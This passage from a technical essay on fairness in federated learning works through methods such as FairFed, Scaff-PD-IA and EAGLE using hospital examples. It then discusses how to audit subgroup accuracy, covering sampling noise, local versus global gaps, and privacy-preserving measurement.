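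*FairFed*, by Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, addresses demographic groups spread over several clients. Each hospital uses whatever method it likes to reduce the gap between groups in its own data. The server computes the gap over all hospitals' data under secure aggregation and compares each hospital's gap with it. It then raises the weight of hospitals that are closer to the overall gap than average and lowers the weight of those further away.

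Suppose the model detects true cases at a rate 10 points lower among older patients than among younger ones overall. The gap is 10 points at one hospital, 30 at another and zero at a third, so the hospitals are 0, 20 and 10 points from the overall gap, and the average distance is 10. The first hospital, whose gap matches the overall one, gains weight, while the third, which has no gap, keeps the weight it had. The method relies on the hospitals' own corrections to shrink the gap, because the server gives more weight to hospitals whose gaps are close to the overall gap, whether or not those gaps are small.

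### Turning the ratio into a difference

None of these methods aims at a particular ratio between the worst-served and best-served clients. Nakakita and colleagues do, with their relative unfairness index $W/B$, the worst-served clients' mean loss divided by the best-served clients'. Training on the ratio directly is unstable, so they use the identity

$$\frac{W}{B}=\varphi+\frac{W-\varphi B}{B},\qquad 0\le\varphi<1.$$

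If $B$ lies between a smallest value $m$ and a largest value $M$ over all the models under consideration, then

$$\varphi+\frac{W-\varphi B}{M}\ \le\ \frac{W}{B}\ \le\ \varphi+\frac{W-\varphi B}{m}.$$

Training minimises $W-\varphi B$, and lowering this difference lowers both limits on the ratio $W/B$. The limits can be far apart. For a model with $W=0.6$ and $B=0.3$, the ratio is 2. If $B$ can range from 0.1 to 0.5, the limits are 1.3 and 5.6 at $\varphi=0.2$, and 1.6 and 4.2 at $\varphi=0.9$. The earlier result that the ratio at the exact minimum never rises as $\varphi$ increases is a better reason to trust the method.

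### Negative weights

Written as a weighted sum of losses and rescaled so that the weights add up to 1, the objective gives client $k$ the weight

$$v_k=\frac{a_k-\varphi b_k}{1-\varphi}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the client's weight in the worst-served mean and $b_k$ is its weight in the best-served mean. With ten hospitals, fractions of one fifth and $\varphi=0.2$, the two worst-served hospitals each get a weight of 0.625, the two best-served each get −0.125, and the other six get zero. The negative weights make training raise the losses of the two best-served hospitals.

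In the two-hospital example, $\varphi=0.5$ gives the second hospital a weight of 2 and the first a weight of −1 as long as the second has the higher loss. If the weights stayed there, the weighted sum would be

$$2F_2(p)-F_1(p)=-\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0$. The model would predict certain death for everyone, and both losses would be infinite. This does not happen, because the first hospital becomes the worse served once $p$ drops below one half, and the weights swap. Training settles at an even chance of survival and losses of 0.69 and 0.69, the same as minimax training. The result is the same for every $\varphi$, since minimax training already leaves no gap here.

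The effect of $\varphi$ shows in the other pair of hospitals, where 100 and 80 per cent of patients survive and minimax training leaves a gap:

| $\varphi$ | First hospital's weight | Second hospital's weight | Predicted survival | First hospital's loss | Second hospital's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
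| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

The ratio improves in every row while both hospitals do worse. At $\varphi=0.5$ the model predicts 0.60, although a higher prediction would lower the loss at both. This happens whenever there are only two clients and one still has a negative weight at the end of training, because their gradients then point in the same direction and a small change to the model would lower both losses.

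### Scaff-PD-IA

The algorithm of Nakakita and colleagues extends Scaff-PD, the minimax method with drift correction, to these weights. The letters IA stand for "integrated ambiguity", their name for the combined set of allowed weights. One round has five steps:

1. Each client computes its loss and a gradient at the shared model and sends both to the server.
2. The server moves the weights a small step towards the mix that makes the weighted loss largest, within the limits that $\varphi$ and the two fractions set.
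3. It combines the gradients with the new weights and sends the result back to the clients.
4. Each client takes several local steps, correcting each one with its own starting gradient and the combined gradient.
5. The server adds up the clients' changes with the same weights, so a negative weight reverses a client's contribution.

Every client takes part in every round and sends two messages, so the method suits hospitals better than phones.

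Nakakita and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges as fast as any method of its kind can. The proof requires every client's loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature $m_f$. It also limits the negative weights. When the worst-served and best-served fractions don't overlap, the condition amounts to

$$\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}<\frac{m_f}{M_f},$$

where $M_f$ is the largest curvature. Otherwise the losses with negative weights could outweigh the others, and the weighted sum might no longer be bowl-shaped. At $\varphi=0.5$ the left side is 1, and the right side is never more than 1, so the guarantee never applies. At $\varphi=0.2$ the largest curvature must be less than four times the smallest. The proof does not cover neural networks for any $\varphi$.

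### Choosing φ

To choose $\varphi$, Nakakita and colleagues propose a score that combines both kinds of fairness, $\sqrt{W}\times\sqrt{W/B}=W/\sqrt{B}$, where lower is better. The developer first trains a model with $\varphi=0$ and records its worst-served loss $W_0$ and best-served loss $B_0$. A third number, $c$, combines the slope of the best-served loss with the curvature of the worst-served loss at that model. For small $\varphi$,

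$$W\approx W_0+\tfrac12\varphi^2c,\qquad B\approx B_0+\varphi c.$$

A small $\varphi$ therefore raises the best-served loss much more than the worst-served loss. Putting these approximations into the score and minimising it gives

$$\varphi=\frac{\sqrt{B_0^2+1.5\,W_0c}-B_0}{1.5\,c}.$$

The weakness is in the score, which improves whenever $B$ rises and $W$ stays the same. For the hospitals where 100 and 80 per cent of patients survive, $c$ is 0.25 and the formula gives $\varphi=0.70$. Both hospitals then have a loss of 0.69, up from 0.22 and 0.50, yet the score improves from 1.06 to 0.83 (last row of the table). A developer who uses the formula should compare both losses with those of the $\varphi=0$ model before accepting the result. In their experiments on images, Nakakita and colleagues simply set $\varphi$ to 0.2.

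A larger $\varphi$ also makes the training losses a less reliable guide to new data. In their generalisation bound, the main error term for clients with equal amounts of data grows with $\sqrt{K\sum_k v_k^2}$, where squaring makes a negative weight count as much as a positive one of the same size. With fractions of one fifth, this square root is 2.2 at $\varphi=0$, 2.9 at $\varphi=0.2$ and 5.0 at $\varphi=0.5$. A client with few held-out records could then appear to meet a limit on the gap during training but exceed it afterwards.

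### A better floor than the theory allows

Nakakita and colleagues compared six methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10. Each task had 100 simulated clients with different mixes of labels, a small two-layer network and 100 rounds of training. The fair methods all used the worst-served fifth of clients. The table shows percentage accuracy on the clients' held-out records, and the 20:20 ratio of losses.

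| Method | MNIST, all | MNIST, worst fifth | MNIST, ratio | CIFAR10, all | CIFAR10, worst fifth | CIFAR10, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 70.8 | 42.4 | 7.97 | 17.0 | 0.1 | 2.14 |
| Scaffold | 74.3 | 60.3 | 3.15 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 1.61 |
| AFL | 89.8 | 83.0 | 2.99 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 1.19 |
| DRFA | 89.7 | 82.7 | 4.38 | 34.0 | 6.2 | 2.28 |
| Scaff-PD | 88.4 | 82.0 | 2.57 | 36.8 | 24.5 | 1.19 |
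| Scaff-PD-IA | 90.1 | 84.8 | 2.48 | 36.9 | 25.0 | 1.17 |

Scaff-PD-IA has the lowest ratio on both tasks, but it improves on Scaff-PD by only 3 per cent on MNIST and 2 per cent on CIFAR10. Most of the improvement over federated averaging comes from methods that target minimum performance.

The more surprising result is the floor. On MNIST, accuracy for the worst-served fifth was 84.8 per cent under Scaff-PD-IA and 82.0 under Scaff-PD, and the best-served fifth also did better, at 95.2 against 94.4. Scaff-PD is the same method with $\varphi=0$. By the earlier derivation, a larger $\varphi$ lowers neither loss at the exact solutions, so the better floor must have some other cause. There are several candidates:

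- Training may have stopped early. The weights moved with a step size of 0.001. If a client starts with an equal share of 0.01 and its loss stays 0.5 above the average, its weight needs about 80 of the 100 rounds to reach the limit of 0.05 under Scaff-PD. The weights were probably still changing when training ended. The wider limits under Scaff-PD-IA then let the worst-served clients gain influence for longer, which could bring the model closer to the minimax solution in the same number of rounds.
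- The theory concerns the loss on training data, while the table reports accuracy on held-out data. A model can have a higher loss and still get more predictions right, and the clients with the lowest accuracy need not be those with the highest loss.
- A neural network has many local minima, and the two methods may have reached different ones.
- The difference may be chance. The results give no error ranges and mention no repeated runs, and the networks randomly switched off half their hidden units during training.

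The first explanation seems the most likely for MNIST, because the best-served clients improved too. A developer could test it by continuing both runs until the weights settle, with several random starts, and comparing the training loss of the worst-served clients. If Scaff-PD reaches the same loss, training for longer would give those clients the better result without negative weights.

Nakakita and colleagues' results agreed with the theory where they could find the exact solutions. They fitted a simple regression to measurements of 30 penguins, with three species as the clients, and searched a fine grid of parameters for the best model. The ratio fell as $\varphi$ rose from 0 to 0.05.

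### Equal loss gaps

The methods so far treat a high loss as poor service, even if the client's outcomes are hard to predict. Erraji and colleagues avoid this with EAGLE, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026. It adds a penalty on the variance of the loss gaps $r_k=F_k-F_k^{*}$ to the average loss. With penalty strength $\lambda$, client $k$'s weight is

$$v_k=1+\frac{4\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}(r_k-r_j)=1+\frac{4\lambda K}{K-1}\,(r_k-\bar r),$$

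where $\bar r$ is the mean loss gap. Before the first round, each client trains a model alone to estimate its own best loss. In each round, the server then sends out the model and the weights. Every client reports its current loss gap and takes its local steps with the gradient multiplied by its weight. The server uses the reported gaps to compute the weights for the next round.

In a synthetic example, one client has two classes that are easy to tell apart, while two others each have classes that overlap heavily. AFL and q-FFL with $q=5$ raised the first client's loss to bring it closer to the others, but EAGLE protected the first client from this increase.

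In the two-hospital example, training for equal loss gaps moves the model in the opposite direction from every other method. The first hospital's best loss is 0 and the second's is 0.69. Both gaps are 0.22 at $p=0.8$, where the losses are 0.22 and 0.92. Average-loss training gives losses of 0.29 and 0.84, which are closer together, but it leaves the first hospital with the larger loss gap. Whether equal gaps count as fairer depends on whether 0.69 really is the lowest loss any model can reach for the second hospital.

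EAGLE can also produce negative weights. A client's weight falls below zero if its loss gap is more than $(K-1)/(4\lambda K)$ below the mean. With five clients, that margin is 0.20 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.067 at $\lambda=3$. Very large weights can make training diverge, so Erraji and colleagues rescale the weights in every round. The rescaling keeps the signs, so a client with a negative weight trains to make its own predictions worse.

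### EAGLE on EMNIST and DirtyMNIST

Erraji and colleagues measured loss gaps on held-out records, where a negative gap means the shared model beats the client's own. Their EMNIST test used a linear model and ten clients whose data differed greatly. Their DirtyMNIST test used a mix of clear digits and digits that people find ambiguous, with the ambiguous share rising from 0 to 100 per cent across five clients.

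| Task | Method | Accuracy | Highest loss gap | Lowest loss gap | Variance of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Federated averaging | 0.692 | 0.106 | −0.459 | 0.033 |
| EMNIST | AFL | 0.687 | 0.152 | −0.477 | 0.037 |
| EMNIST | q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.692 | 0.104 | −0.464 | 0.032 |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda=1$ | 0.687 | 0.073 | −0.381 | 0.020 |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda=5$ | 0.650 | 0.203 | −0.245 | 0.020 |
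| DirtyMNIST | Federated averaging | 0.889 | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 |
| DirtyMNIST | AFL | 0.882 | −0.016 | −0.822 | 0.083 |
| DirtyMNIST | q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.889 | −0.084 | −0.886 | 0.084 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda=0.3$ | 0.897 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda=1$ | 0.843 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, $\lambda=3$ | 0.818 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 |

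On EMNIST, EAGLE with $\lambda=1$ cut the variance by about 40 per cent and lowered the highest loss gap from 0.106 to 0.073, while accuracy fell by half a point. The highest gap varied a great deal over the four runs, so its improvement could be due to chance. The strongest result in favour of the method came from the convolutional network on the same split, where the highest gap fell from 0.294 to 0.063 and average accuracy stayed at 84.4 per cent.

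On the linear model, strengthening the penalty from $\lambda=1$ to $\lambda=5$ left the variance unchanged but worsened both the highest and lowest gaps.

On DirtyMNIST, EAGLE with $\lambda=3$ cut the variance from 0.081 to 0.005, but accuracy fell from 0.889 to 0.818 and the highest loss gap rose from −0.083 to 0.322. The lowest gap also rose above zero, which means that every client did worse than it would have done alone, whereas every client had done better under federated averaging. Hospitals with such results would therefore have no reason to take part.

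Negative weights help to explain this. The clients share the same best model, so their objectives conflicted little, but some gained much more from joining than others. The gaps under federated averaging ran from −0.877 to −0.083, so the lowest was at least 0.16 below the mean of the five. At $\lambda=3$, a client's weight turns negative once its gap is more than 0.067 below the mean. Training from the federated averaging model would therefore raise the loss of the client that had gained most.

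The small values of $\lambda$ did better, but not as intended. At $\lambda=0.3$, accuracy and the highest loss gap improved slightly, while the variance rose from 0.081 to 0.086. No setting on DirtyMNIST improved on federated averaging in both the highest gap and the variance. Erraji and colleagues warn that the method depends on careful tuning of $\lambda$. They also prove a bound on how much the penalty can reduce average performance. The part of the bound that longer training can't remove grows in proportion to $\lambda^2$.

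### Who sets the standard for a loss gap

An accurate loss gap depends on an accurate estimate of the client's own best loss. The client needs enough examples to train a good model alone, and its local training has to come close to the optimum. Erraji and colleagues stop local training when the loss stops falling or training reaches a limit on passes through the data. They acknowledge that this may miss the optimum of a neural network. If a hospital could reach a loss of 0.30 by training alone but stops at 0.40, a shared model with a loss of 0.45 appears to have a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.15, and the hospital gets less weight than it should.

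One of their own tests shows how noisy the estimates are. When they split EMNIST so that all ten clients had almost identical data, the true gaps should have been nearly equal. Under federated averaging with the linear model, the estimated gaps still ranged from −2.57 to −2.08, with a variance of 0.017. Changing $\lambda$ barely affected the variance. Some of the spread in the other tests is probably also noise, and a method that tries to remove it will shift weight between clients for no good reason.

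Clients can also exploit the measure. A hospital that reports a best loss of 0.15 when the true value is 0.35 adds 0.20 to its loss gap and gains weight in every round. The server can't check this directly because it has neither the hospital's records nor its local model.

The second objection is that the shared model is held to a low standard for a client with poor data. In the pulse oximeter case the problem was bad measurements, but too few records has the same effect. Suppose a small hospital reaches a loss of 0.90 alone and 0.50 with the shared model, while a large one reaches 0.35 alone and 0.40 with the shared model. The loss gaps are −0.40 and 0.05. With $\lambda=1$, EAGLE gives the small hospital a weight of −0.8 and the large one 2.8. Training then raises the small hospital's loss because it gained more from joining, even though its loss is already higher than the large hospital's.

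The server could prevent this by setting negative weights to zero. Training would then not directly push any client's loss up, although the loss may still rise as a side effect. The server could also count every negative gap as zero, so that a large gain never lowers a client's weight. EAGLE includes neither change, and both would weaken its pull towards equal gaps. The earlier requirement that no hospital's loss gap exceed zero avoids the problem because the gaps need not be equal.

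### Two hospitals under every requirement

The patients at the two example hospitals look identical, so in this example the methods differ only in the share of the total weight the second hospital ends up with. The table assumes equal numbers of records and exact training, and its last two columns were calculated from unrounded values.

| Requirement or method | Second hospital's weight | First hospital's loss | Second hospital's loss | Difference | Average loss |
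|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Every loss at most 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Minimax | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Softened minimax, $\mu=0.1$ | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| q-FFL, $q=1$ | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| GIFAIR-FL, $\lambda=0.2$ | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
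| Relative unfairness, any $\varphi$ | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Equal loss gaps | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

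## Checking whether the requirement is met

The losses in the two-hospital example were exact because the example states how many patients survive. A real auditor must estimate them from held-out records. The auditor may have few records for the subgroup that most needs protection, and privacy rules may prevent the auditor from seeing each hospital's results.

### Showing that a subgroup meets a floor

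Suppose a requirement sets a minimum accuracy of 0.80 for patients over 80, and the model is right about 80 of the 100 such patients in the held-out records. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured proportion, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04.$$

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.72 to 0.88, so the test does not show whether the model meets the floor. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 0.80 gets 87 or more patients right about one time in twenty, so the model would need to get at least 87 right to show that it meets the floor at the usual standard of evidence.

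The requirement has to state whether the model passes when the test is inconclusive. One rule passes the model only if the test rules out a true accuracy below 0.80, and another passes it unless the test rules out a true accuracy of 0.80 or more. With 80 right answers, the model fails under the first rule and passes under the second. The first seems right for a mortality model, since patients are the ones harmed by a wrong pass, but it requires many test records. A model with a true accuracy of 0.85 needs about 370 records for an 80 per cent chance of passing, and one with a true accuracy of 0.82 needs about 2,400.

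Testing many subgroups makes both rules less reliable. If ten hospitals each have an 80 per cent chance of passing under the first rule, all ten pass only 11 per cent of the time. Under the second rule, if ten hospitals are exactly at the floor and each has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. Testing each hospital at the 0.5 per cent level brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent.

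### Gaps made of noise

Chance is about as likely to raise a single subgroup's measured accuracy as to lower it. It almost always widens a measured gap, though, because the clients that look best and worst are partly the luckiest and unluckiest. Take 100 clients that all have a true accuracy of 0.80, with 50 test cases each. The standard error for each client is 0.057, and the best and worst fifths of a bell-shaped distribution lie on average 1.4 standard errors from its centre. The auditor can expect to see roughly this:

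| Measure | True value | Expected measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the worst-served fifth | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Best fifth minus worst fifth | 0 | 0.16 |
| Highest client minus lowest | 0 | 0.28 |
| Error rate of the worst fifth divided by that of the best | 1 | 2.3 |
| Variance across clients | 0 | 0.0032 |

A model with the same true error rate in every group can still fail a limit of 2 on the error ratio, because sampling noise makes the measured rates differ. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that all six measures of spread they examined tend to overestimate the true spread. The overestimate grows with more groups or smaller test sets, so a model can look less even across 40 languages than across 15 age groups when the true spread is the same.

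For the variance they give an exact correction. If $Y_k$ is client $k$'s measured accuracy, $\mu_k$ its true accuracy and $\sigma_k^2$ the square of its standard error, then on average

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

The auditor estimates each $\sigma_k^2$ as $Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$, subtracts the mean of these estimates from the measured variance, and sets a negative result to zero. If the 100 clients had a measured standard deviation of 0.08, about half the variance would be noise, and the true standard deviation would be about 0.057.

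The corrected variance should still be reported with a confidence interval. Auditors often use the bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from each client's test records, recalculates the measure many times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. But each redrawn sample adds a second round of chance error to the error already in the records. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups 1,000 times, the bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. After they subtracted both rounds of error, roughly $2Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$ for each group, more than 99 per cent of the intervals contained it. When the groups differed in accuracy, 93 to 95 per cent of the intervals contained the true variance, compared with 60 to 68 per cent under the single correction.

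Correcting the intervals twice can change an audit's conclusion. In one study, researchers trained a model to predict high incomes from US census data and compared how often it detected high earners of different ages and races. The ordinary intervals for the variance in detection rates excluded zero, but the twice-corrected ones included it. The smallest age group made up 0.1 per cent of the test data, about 15 people.

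The difference or ratio between fifths has no equally simple formula, so an auditor can split each client's test records in half, use one half to pick the worst and best fifths of clients, and measure those clients on the other half. In the example with equal clients, the expected difference is then zero. When clients really differ, this method tends to understate the gap, because the first half will not pick exactly the right clients.

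Removing noise from a measured gap doesn't prove that the true gap is small. To show that two groups with accuracies near 0.80 differ by at most 0.05, an auditor needs about 350 test cases per group, even if the measured difference is zero.

### No gap at any hospital, but a gap overall

Suppose the model is right for 90 per cent of patients in each of two demographic groups at hospital A, and for 70 per cent in each group at hospital B. Each hospital tests 1,000 patients, but 90 per cent of A's patients belong to group 1 and 90 per cent of B's belong to group 2.

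| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.90 (900 patients) | 0.90 (100 patients) | 0 |
| Hospital B | 0.70 (100 patients) | 0.70 (900 patients) | 0 |
| Both hospitals | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Conversely, each hospital can have a gap when there is none overall. For example, if each group is the same size at A as at B, and the model is right for 90 per cent of group 1 and 70 per cent of group 2 at A but the reverse at B, the gap is 0.20 at each hospital and zero overall.

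A little algebra separates the two sources. Let $a_k$ be the share of group 1's patients who attend hospital $k$, $b_k$ the share of group 2's, and $A_{1k}$ and $A_{2k}$ the groups' accuracies there. Then

$$\text{overall gap}=\sum_k a_k\,(A_{1k}-A_{2k})+\sum_k (a_k-b_k)\,A_{2k}.$$

The first sum comes from gaps inside hospitals and the second from the groups attending different hospitals. In the table, the first is 0 and the second is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.16. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) similarly concludes, for a wider class of measures, that small local gaps do not ensure a small global gap, but that local gaps and heterogeneity together limit it. The remedy here is to improve predictions at hospital B, since there are no gaps within hospitals to reduce. FairFed, which gives more weight to hospitals whose gap is close to the overall one, would leave the weights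 unchanged because both hospitals are equally far from it.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, describe the difference using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Z$ be a person's group, $\hat Y$ the model's decision and $S$ the client. The global disparity is $I(Z;\hat Y)$, the information that decisions carry about group membership. The local disparity is $I(Z;\hat Y\mid S)$, the same quantity once the client is known. Both are zero when decisions are independent of group in the relevant sense. They split into non-negative parts:

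$$I(Z;\hat Y)=\text{unique}+\text{redundant},\qquad I(Z;\hat Y\mid S)=\text{unique}+\text{masked}.$$

The unique part is the smallest value that $I(Z;\hat Y\mid S)$ can take over all joint distributions in which group and decision are related as observed, and so are group and client. Subtracting it from the two disparities gives the other parts. Hamman and Dutta illustrate them with two banks:

- Unique disparity: men and women are spread evenly across the banks, and the model approves only men. Both disparities are 1 bit.
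- Redundant disparity: 90 per cent of one bank's customers are women and 90 per cent of the other's are men. The model approves everyone at the second bank and nobody at the first. The local disparity is 0 and the global disparity is 0.53 bits.
- Masked disparity: the model approves only men at one bank and only women at the other, with both evenly spread. The local disparity is 1 bit and the global disparity is 0.

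A model with no local disparity therefore still has a global one whenever the redundant part is above zero, and a globally fair model is locally unfair whenever the masked part is above zero. If every client has the same mix of groups, the redundant part is zero, so a model with no local disparity has no global disparity either.

Counts by client, group and true outcome, which clients can add together, are enough to calculate the highest accuracy that any method could reach under given limits on global and local disparity. Accuracy trades off mainly against global fairness when redundant disparity dominates, and mainly against local fairness when masked disparity dominates. But the calculation ignores how well the model's inputs predict the outcome, so a real model may fall far short of this accuracy.

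The decomposition is defined for approval decisions. To apply it to accuracy, an auditor replaces the decision with whether the prediction was right. The hospitals in the table then have 0.03 bits of global disparity, all of it redundant. But bits are a poor unit for a requirement, because a small group contributes little to the total. If 1 per cent of patients had an accuracy of 0.50 and the rest 0.90, the disparity would be only 0.007 bits, despite a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor can use the decomposition to find out where a gap comes from but should state the gap in percentage points.

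### Measuring subgroups without seeing clients

Secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of what clients send, still allows exact measurement of anything that clients can express as a sum:

| Measure | What each client adds to the sum |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of each demographic group | Right answers and test records for the group |
| Variance across clients, corrected for noise | Its accuracy, the square of its accuracy, and its estimated $\sigma_k^2$ |
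| Worst-served fifth, or share of clients below a floor | A 1 for the accuracy band it falls in and a 0 for every other band |

The last row gives results only to within a band. Ezzeldin and colleagues show how the server can compute the overall gap between two groups without learning any client's figures. The clients first add up how many people each group has across all clients. Each client then divides its number of right answers for each group by that group's total and subtracts one result from the other. Their version counts detected cases instead of right answers. Hospital A in the table sends 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72, hospital B sends 0.07 − 0.63 = −0.56, and the sum is the overall gap, 0.16. Neither number is the hospital's own gap, which is zero at both hospitals.

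With only two hospitals, however, each can subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. Cormode and Markov (2022) note this weakness in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, and it is why systems add differential privacy. They compare how much error different protections add to a measured accuracy. Secure aggregation alone adds none. If clients also add small amounts of noise before the summing, the error is on the order of $1/(\varepsilon M)$ for $M$ clients with one example each. If every client instead randomises its own answer so that it doesn't have to trust the summing, the error is on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt M)$.

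With $\varepsilon=1$ and 100 clients, these errors are about 1 point for noise in the sum and 10 points for randomised answers. The sampling error is 4 points, so noise in the sum matters little, while randomising each answer makes the result useless for a subgroup of this size. The error is larger if phones must also hide whether they belong to the subgroup. If 100 of 10,000 phones belong to speakers of a dialect, randomised answers leave an error of about 96 in the count of correct predictions for those speakers, when the true count is about 80.

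The amount of noise also depends on whom it protects. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) distinguishes between hiding one patient's records and hiding whether a whole institution took part. The noise needed to hide one patient changes a count by about $1/\varepsilon$. Hiding a hospital with 500 older patients takes about 500 times as much noise, which would swamp the older patients' figures in a group of ten hospitals. The review also warns that noise added during training can harm rare groups and small sites most, and recommends reporting the privacy settings with the results for each site and subgroup.

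AUC is harder to measure privately than accuracy because it compares patients at different hospitals. In Cormode and Markov's method, clients add up histograms of the model's scores for positive and negative cases, and the server can calculate AUC from the totals. *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) tested another method, which adds noise, and found that its AUC was unusable when the clients had little data in total. Although the paper proposes a rival method, the finding is plausible because the original experiments with the noisy method used 458,407 test samples.

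These checks require knowing who belongs to each group. When each phone knows its owner's group, *PrivFairFL* (2022) computes group totals cryptographically and adds noise before releasing them. If nobody has recorded the group, an auditor may have to estimate it, for example from surname and address. Suppose the true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.70, the groups are equally large, and the estimate wrongly assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured accuracies are then 0.86 and 0.74, so the gap looks like 0.12 instead of 0.20. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) bounds such errors, which depend on whether the outcome is still related to true membership among people with the same estimate. Small samples can instead exaggerate a gap.

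### The table an audit should contain

In this invented example, a developer wants to replace a mortality model. The requirement is an accuracy of at least 0.80 for both younger and older patients, with a difference of at most 0.05 between the two groups. Ten participating hospitals held out 8,000 records, and three hospitals that took no part in training supplied another 1,000. Older patients make up a fifth of each set. The figures are accuracies with 95 per cent intervals.

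| | Participating, current model | Participating, new model | Held-out hospitals, current model | Held-out hospitals, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 (0.89–0.91) | 0.86 (0.85–0.87) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) |
| Younger patients | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.87 (0.86–0.88) | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) |
| Older patients (floor) | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) | 0.80 (0.74–0.86) | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) |
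| Difference | 0.10 (0.08–0.12) | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) | 0.11 (0.05–0.17) | 0.07 (0.01–0.13) |
| Ratio of error rates | 2.3 (2.0–2.6) | 1.3 (1.2–1.5) | 2.2 (1.6–3.2) | 1.5 (1.1–2.1) |

The rows above the last two show levelling down, but a reader who saw only the last two would approve the new model. At the participating hospitals, the gap between younger and older patients fell by 6 points, 5 of which came from worse predictions for younger patients. The new model makes 320 more errors on younger patients and 16 fewer on older ones. Typical signs of levelling down are a gap that narrows while the average drops, performance for the worst-served group that barely changes, and a better-served group that loses more than the other gains.

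The evidence is enough to conclude that the new model meets the floor at the participating hospitals, but not that it meets the limit on the difference, because the interval extends to 0.06. The data from the held-out hospitals settle neither question. Their intervals cover only chance variation among patients at those three hospitals, and a fourth hospital could differ by more. In *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*, 5.7 per cent of patients at the outside hospital developed delirium, compared with 13.8 per cent in the development data. The models overestimated the risk there, and the small number of cases made the intervals wide.

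The auditor should judge a one-point change, like the one for older patients, by counting the patients whose outcomes only one of the two models predicted correctly. This detects small differences better than comparing two confidence intervals, because both models made predictions for the same patients.

The audit should also list each hospital's result next to that of a model the hospital trained alone, which is the comparison the loss gap makes. *Benefits of the Federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025) makes the same comparison and notes that federations rarely share detailed statistics for each client. *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities* reports that federated training across three hospital branches in Taiwan lowered the AUC in Taipei from 0.96 to 0.90 and raised it at the other two. A table with only the federated results would not show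 the drop in Taipei.

### What the table leaves out

Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi argue in *Fairness in Federated Learning* that such measures leave out much of what fairness involves. Most of the 121 papers they reviewed treat fairness as a property of a server and its clients. But when the client is a hospital, a bad prediction harms the patients. Equal performance across hospitals doesn't show who those patients are, what the hospital does with the predictions, or who dropped out because their device was too slow. Fewer than 10 per cent of the papers tested their methods on data from the field they claimed to help. Most used artificial clients, with a rare class standing in for a disadvantaged group.

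The objection applies even to a careful audit. Suppose two hospitals both have an accuracy of 0.83 for older patients. One uses the model to choose patients for an extra check, so a false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time. The other uses it to decide who is too ill to benefit from intensive care, so a false alarm may lead to a patient's death. The two hospitals would have identical rows in the table. Lum and colleagues likewise say that auditors cannot tell from measured disparities whether a disparity is acceptable or whether they chose the right groups.

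The strongest reply is that without these measurements, nobody can find out who is harmed. Mittelstadt's example of the lung-cancer system that misses more cases among Black patients depends on someone counting missed cases by race. Taik and colleagues also ask for detailed metrics, including group fairness measures and drop-out rates, and for monitoring after deployment. I think this reply justifies measuring subgroups, but not measuring only accuracy. At the second hospital, the floor should apply to false alarms among older patients, and someone should follow what happens to the patients the model flags.

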